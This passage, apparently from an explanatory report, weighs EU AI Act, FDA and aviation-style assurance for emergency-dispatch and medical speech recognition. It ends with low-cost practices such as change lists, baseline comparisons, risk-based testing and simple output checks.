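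The EU database will be public for most high-risk systems and should contain their instructions for use, including the declared accuracy. It won't contain the full technical file. Under a similar rule, someone in Seattle asking about transfers to the nurse line would still lack the outcome data, because a supplier's accuracy figure doesn't show what happened to the callers.

Approval means that someone outside the sales department has had to define the product's purpose, name its risks and set pass marks before the results were known. With the FDA, an outside reviewer has also judged whether those pass marks were reasonable. This is a strong reason to prefer an authorised device for a critical task. Buyers still need to test it locally, because a regulator who judges a device for the whole country can't know how callers in one county pronounce local street names.

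### Where the comparison with aviation fails

Aviation's methods assume that a designer can describe the conditions in which a system will operate. The FAA lists this as an open research question for AI, and it is harder for emergency speech. The range of pressures an altimeter must measure is known, but a call-taker may hear a child, a foreign language and a barking dog within ten minutes, and nobody can list all such combinations beforehand.

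Acceptable error rates also differ widely. A recogniser that gets 1% of addresses wrong can still help a call-taker who listens to the caller, but no authority would accept a flight-control computer that gave a wrong command once in 100 uses. Applying aviation's strictest standard to the recogniser would ban it even where it prevents more errors than it causes.

Cost is the strongest objection to copying aviation. A police force might use speech recognition to find old interviews that mention a particular car. If the search misses one, a detective can look for it another way. Full certification of every vocabulary change might cost more than the software and delay the correction of obvious mistakes. The FAA's approach supports lighter rules for such a search, since it requires less assurance where the risk is lower.

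The level of testing has to depend on how the software is used, however. If the force later connects the same recogniser to live radio and lets it identify cars for officers to stop, a wrong character can put somebody in danger. The recogniser then needs more rigorous testing, even though the software hasn't changed.

The most disputed point is whether rules should be lighter when a person checks the software's output. Suppliers argue that their software only advises, and regulators accept part of this argument. US device law excludes some software whose recommendations a professional can review independently, and the AI Act exempts some systems that only prepare for a human assessment. A person can prevent most of the harm if they have information that didn't come from the system, as a call-taker does when she has heard the address herself.

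The argument is much weaker when the person depends on the system's output or is too tired to check it. If a doctor catches 90% of a scribe's critical errors early in a shift but only 40% at the end, six times as many get through at the end, although the product and its legal description are the same.

Lighter rules are therefore reasonable if the reviewer has independent information and enough time to use it, and if the service has measured how many errors reviewers catch. A contract clause saying "the clinician remains responsible" does not show that these conditions are met. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to support effective human oversight, and it mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

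Under medical-device rules, a change plan works well for changes that a manufacturer can foresee, such as new drug names. For a speech system, it works less well if callers' language changes suddenly or an outside company withdraws a model. Changing the plan generally requires a new application, so a strict plan can leave a fault in place for longer. A service that writes its own plan should include an emergency route, with fewer tests before release, a small first group of users and full tests soon afterwards.

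### Practices that transfer at modest cost

A speech service can usefully borrow practices from these fields, mostly documentation and disciplined procedure. A small emergency centre could adopt the following ones without setting up a certification department.

1. **A change list.** The supplier and the centre agree on which changes may happen without a new decision, such as adding street names from the county's register. Each entry has its own test and pass mark. Any other change waits for approval.
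2. **Two comparisons.** Each candidate runs against the current version and against the version that the centre first accepted. The recordings and reference transcripts already exist, so the second comparison costs mostly computer time.
3. **A fixed response to failure.** An update that misses its pass mark stays out, and the centre records why. Nobody may repeat the test until someone has found a cause that would justify it.
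4. **Levels of testing.** The centre sorts functions by the worst plausible result of an error. Searching old calls might need a quick check, an address on the dispatcher's screen a paired test, and a live medical alert a clinical evaluation as well.
5. **No live learning for critical outputs.** Staff corrections wait, once people have checked them, for the next retraining.
6. **A simple check around the model.** Aviation researchers are studying monitors that watch an AI system's output and hand over to a simpler backup if it leaves safe limits. A dispatch screen could flag any address that isn't on the map, or any dose above the drug's maximum, and ask the person to enter it by hand. This catches impossible values only.
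7. **A version history that staff can read.** It lists what changed, what got better or worse, and any known confusion. A call-taker who knows that the new version mixes up "four" and "forty" can listen for it.

The more expensive practices include certification by an outside body, tracing every requirement through the design, and large clinical trials. A single centre can seldom afford them, but several centres that use the same product could share a test and its cost if each adds a sample of its own calls. For a live alert that may determine whether an ambulance is sent, centres should expect the supplier to pay for much of this work before asking them to buy.
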